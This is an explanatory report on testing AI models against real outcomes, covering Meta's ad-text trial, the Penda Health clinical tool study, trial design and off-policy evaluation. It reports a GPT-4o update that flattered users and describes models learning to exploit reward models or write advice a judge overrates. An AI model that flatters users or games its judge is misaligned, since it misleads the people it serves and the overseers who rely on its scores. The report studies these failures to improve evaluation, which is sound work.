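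The trial is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change real outcomes. If AdLlama had only learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, actual clicks would not have risen. But the cause of the gain is harder to identify, because the trial measured the whole effect of giving advertisers the model, including whether they chose to use its suggestions. AdLlama's texts may have been better, or advertisers may have given Facebook's delivery system more variations from which to pick a successful one.

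This trial is weaker evidence about AI feedback because the reward model learned from people's clicks rather than an AI judge's opinions. The trial also had no control reward, such as a random one, to show whether the click data mattered. A click doesn't necessarily benefit the advertiser, either. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to measure precisely. An ad text that attracts curious people who buy nothing would count as a success.

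### Clinical advice in Nairobi

The closest real counterpart to this report's imagined clinic is Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's tool AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

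Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had it with 18,990 visits to clinicians who didn't. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That amounts to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

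Patients' own reports were less conclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. The difference could plausibly be anything from 0.1 points in favour of no tool to 1.1 points in favour of the tool, even before accounting for each clinician seeing many patients. Detecting a true difference of half a point would take about 24,000 answers in each group, three times as many as the study had.

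The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than in the care. This is most likely for history-taking errors, which had the largest reduction, 32%. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial that measures patient outcomes would be very useful.

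The study compared having a tool with having none, so it can't show what any stage of GPT-4o's training contributed. It does show that results depend heavily on how a clinic uses a model. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which chance could explain. Penda made the tool faster during that month, then began to coach clinicians and show them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The reduction afterwards was three times as large. A developer who gave the trained model to well-coached doctors and the untrained one to doctors without coaching could easily mistake the effect of coaching for an effect of training.

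Members of the public may benefit even less from a capable model, because they have to know what to tell it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,300 people in Britain to one of three chatbots or to their usual sources of information, and asked them to respond to medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but people who used the models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. Testing the models alone would not have revealed this problem. This trial also compared having a model with having none.

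### When users prefer the worse model

Live tests often measure whether users like a model's answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had done well in automated tests and in a live comparison among a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

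The live comparison was an experiment with real users, but it measured their approval. Other research suggests this wasn't an isolated failure. Batista and Griffiths describe studies in which people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, although the flattery had made them more certain and more extreme in their views. The clinic's patients might likewise prefer a model that tells them they don't need to go to hospital. A trial has to record what happened to patients as well as what they thought of the advice.

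### A trial with three arms

A trial of AI feedback at the clinic needs three arms: doctors working without a model, doctors using the model before it was trained on AI feedback, and doctors using it after that training. Comparing the last two arms shows what the training added. The clinic also needs the first arm to judge whether to use either model, since the trained model can beat the untrained one and still do more harm than good.

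The models should differ only in training. Both should have the same screen, the same speed and the best instructions the developer can find for each, and doctors shouldn't know which model they are using. If it would be practical for the clinic to collect several answers from the untrained model and take a vote, the untrained arm should do that. Another arm, using a model trained on a control reward such as answer-key or random rewards, would show whether the judge's scores caused the gain.

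Penda's system would suit such a trial because it works with any language model. It also has a "shadow mode", in which the model reads the notes and stores its advice without showing it, so researchers could record both models' advice for every patient, including those whose doctors saw none.

#### Doctors or patients

Randomising by patient would give the most independent cases, but doctors learn from the advice they see, and would carry what they learned from the trained model to patients in another arm. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Randomising by doctor limits this carry-over, although doctors in the same clinic may still talk to one another.

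Comparing the trained model with the untrained one requires a larger trial. Suppose doctors make treatment errors in 50% of visits with the untrained model and 48% with the trained one. If visits were independent, the trial would need about 9,800 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose also that each doctor sees 400 patients, and that results for the same doctor's patients have a correlation of 0.01. Each arm would then need about five times as many visits, or 49,000, and roughly 120 doctors, which is more than the 106 clinicians in Penda's whole study.

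Shadow mode can reduce these numbers. If the two models recommend the same action for 90% of patients, nearly all of the difference between them must come from the other 10%, so an overall difference of 2 points means a difference of about 20 points among those patients. Before allowing for correlation, the trial would need only about 100 of them per arm, and researchers could find them in about 1,000 visits. The comparison is fair if both models read the notes before the doctor sees any advice, because the choice of patients then doesn't depend on the arm. Researchers should still check some patients for whom the models agreed, because two models can recommend the same action with explanations that differ in persuasiveness, and in the news experiment longer explanations changed more answers.

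#### What to fix in advance

Before the trial begins, the researchers should publish the main outcome, the penalty they assign to each kind of error and the number of patients. For the clinic, the main outcome could be the average penalty per patient, with 10 for a wrong treatment and 1 for a referral.

They should also list the harms they will count, such as serious illnesses that doctors missed and patients who returned within a week, and state how many would lead them to stop the trial. They should count these harms separately for each important group, as with the pregnant patients in the earlier example.

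### What past records leave out

A trial on this scale is expensive, so developers often use records of decisions that doctors have already made. But each patient's record shows only what happened after the action the doctor chose.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines records that show outcomes for only some cases, in settings such as bail. If a court releases a defendant before trial, the record later shows whether the defendant returned to court, but there is no such outcome for a defendant kept in jail. The missing cases aren't a random sample, because the court may have jailed people for reasons that aren't in the file, such as how they behaved at the hearing. Released defendants would then be less risky than jailed defendants with identical files, and a model tested only on those released would seem to predict risk better than it does.

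Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), got around this by using differences in strictness between decision-makers. Suppose the clinic assigns patients to doctors at random. A cautious doctor treats 600 of 1,000 patients on the spot, and 40 of those treatments prove wrong. A bolder doctor treats 800 of another 1,000, and 60 prove wrong. The developer asks the model to pick the 200 riskiest of the bolder doctor's 800 treated patients and refer them instead. That leaves 600 treated patients, as many as the cautious doctor treated, and the record contains the outcome for each. If only 25 of these treatments proved wrong, the model chose better than the cautious doctor did.

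This method lets the developer test what would have happened if the model had referred some patients whom the bolder doctor treated, but not if it had treated patients whom that doctor referred. It fails if the bolder doctor gets the easier cases.

### Reweighting the record

When the past choice between two actions was partly a matter of chance, developers can estimate the cost of a new policy by giving more weight to its rarer choices. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and the simplest version is inverse-probability weighting. The developer keeps only the patients for whom the doctor did what the model would have done, and divides each one's cost by the probability of that action:

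estimated cost per patient = (1/n) × Σ (cost / probability of the action taken).

Here n is the number of all patients in the record, including those the developer left out of the sum.

Suppose the clinic's record has 1,000 patients, 600 with reassuring notes and 400 with worrying notes. Doctors usually treated the first group on the spot and usually referred the second. A wrong treatment counts as a loss of 10 and a referral as a loss of 1.

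| Notes | Patients | Chance of treatment | Treated | Wrong treatments | Recorded cost | Reweighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 600 | 90% | 540 | 27 | 270 | 300 |
| Worrying | 400 | 25% | 100 | 30 | 300 | 1,200 |

A developer wants to know what would happen if a new model advised treating everyone. Dividing each group's recorded treatment cost by its probability of being treated gives 300 + 1,200 = 1,500, or 1.5 per patient, so treating everyone would be worse than referring everyone at a cost of 1 each. The 640 treated patients in the record cost only 570 in total, or 0.89 each, because most of them had reassuring notes.

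The same record can test a second model, which treats patients with reassuring notes and refers the rest. Doctors referred 300 of the 400 patients with worrying notes, a share of 0.75, and 300 / 0.75 = 400. The model's estimated total cost is 300 + 400 = 700. Doctors' actual decisions cost 930, so the model would have improved on them.

Both estimates assume that the notes contain everything that influenced the doctors and also affected the result, and this can't be checked from the recorded data. If, among patients with worrying notes, doctors treated those who looked well in person, the other 300 would have done worse under treatment than the record suggests, and the true cost of treating everyone would be above 1.5.

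The estimate also becomes unstable when the model often chooses something that doctors rarely did. If doctors had treated only 1% of the patients with worrying notes, each wrong treatment would add 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 to the estimated total. If they never treated a certain kind of patient, the record contains no data on the results of treating them. A clinic can prepare for this by choosing at random in some cases where its doctors consider both options acceptable, and recording the probabilities.

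Text makes the problem worse, because two models seldom write the same letter. As in the earlier 200-token example, a small rise in each token's probability can make a whole letter about 80 times more probable. One letter from the untrained model would then count as 80, and a few letters would determine the result. The developer should usually reweight by the decision the letter recommends, which has only a few possible values, although this ignores any effect of the wording.

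Meta's reward model also learned from past records. Comparing texts for otherwise identical advertisements ruled out many other explanations for a difference in clicks. But people had written these texts before the tool existed, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the model couldn't try new styles and learn from the response. Meta therefore needed the live trial to find out how AdLlama's own texts would perform.

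### When a cheap measure can replace the outcome

Outcomes are often slow, rare or expensive to observe, so developers measure something easier, such as clicks in place of purchases or a judge's score in place of a patient's recovery. Medical statisticians call such a measure a surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) requires that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the outcome and capture the whole effect of the treatment, so that among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome doesn't depend on who got the treatment.

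A judge's score can meet the first condition but fail the second. Suppose the untrained model's advice is right 90% of the time when the judge scores it 0.9. After training on that judge, advice with the same score may be right only 75% of the time, because the model has learned to write advice that the judge overrates. The score still ranks good advice above bad, but a rise in the average score no longer shows that the advice has improved.

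The Penda study shows how much the choice of measure can matter even without such training. Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and o3 rate the visits under the same instructions as the physicians. The models agreed with individual physicians at least as well as the physicians agreed with each other, which would usually be a good reason to use them instead. But AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 22% and 19% according to the models' ratings, compared with 13% according to the physicians'. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that AI Consult uses, encouraged the kind of notes that other OpenAI models rate highly.

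Penda's own indicator, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning, changed even more. It was 20% among clinicians with the tool and 40% among the others, while diagnostic errors fell by only 16%. The warnings were related to diagnostic errors, which physicians found in 46% of visits that ended in red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended in yellow and 21% of those that ended in green. For the choice of tests, however, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. A clinic that tracked only the warnings would have overestimated the improvement in its choice of tests.

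Landesberg and Narayan, in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), propose a way to correct for a judge that is too lenient or too strict. The developer measures the real outcome, which is expensive to obtain, for a small sample of answers and fits a curve that converts scores into expected outcomes. The developer then uses the curve to estimate outcomes for the many answers that have only a score. This works provided that the curve also holds for the model under test.

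The developer can check that condition with a few more labels. Suppose the untrained model's advice is right 80% of the time, and the curve fitted to it predicts 84% for the trained model. Doctors then assess 200 randomly chosen answers from the trained model and find that 76% are right. The prediction was too high by 8 points, give or take 6. The apparent gain of 4 points came from the judge, and the trained model may be worse than the untrained one. The developer needs a new curve for the trained model, and another check after each further round of training with the same judge.
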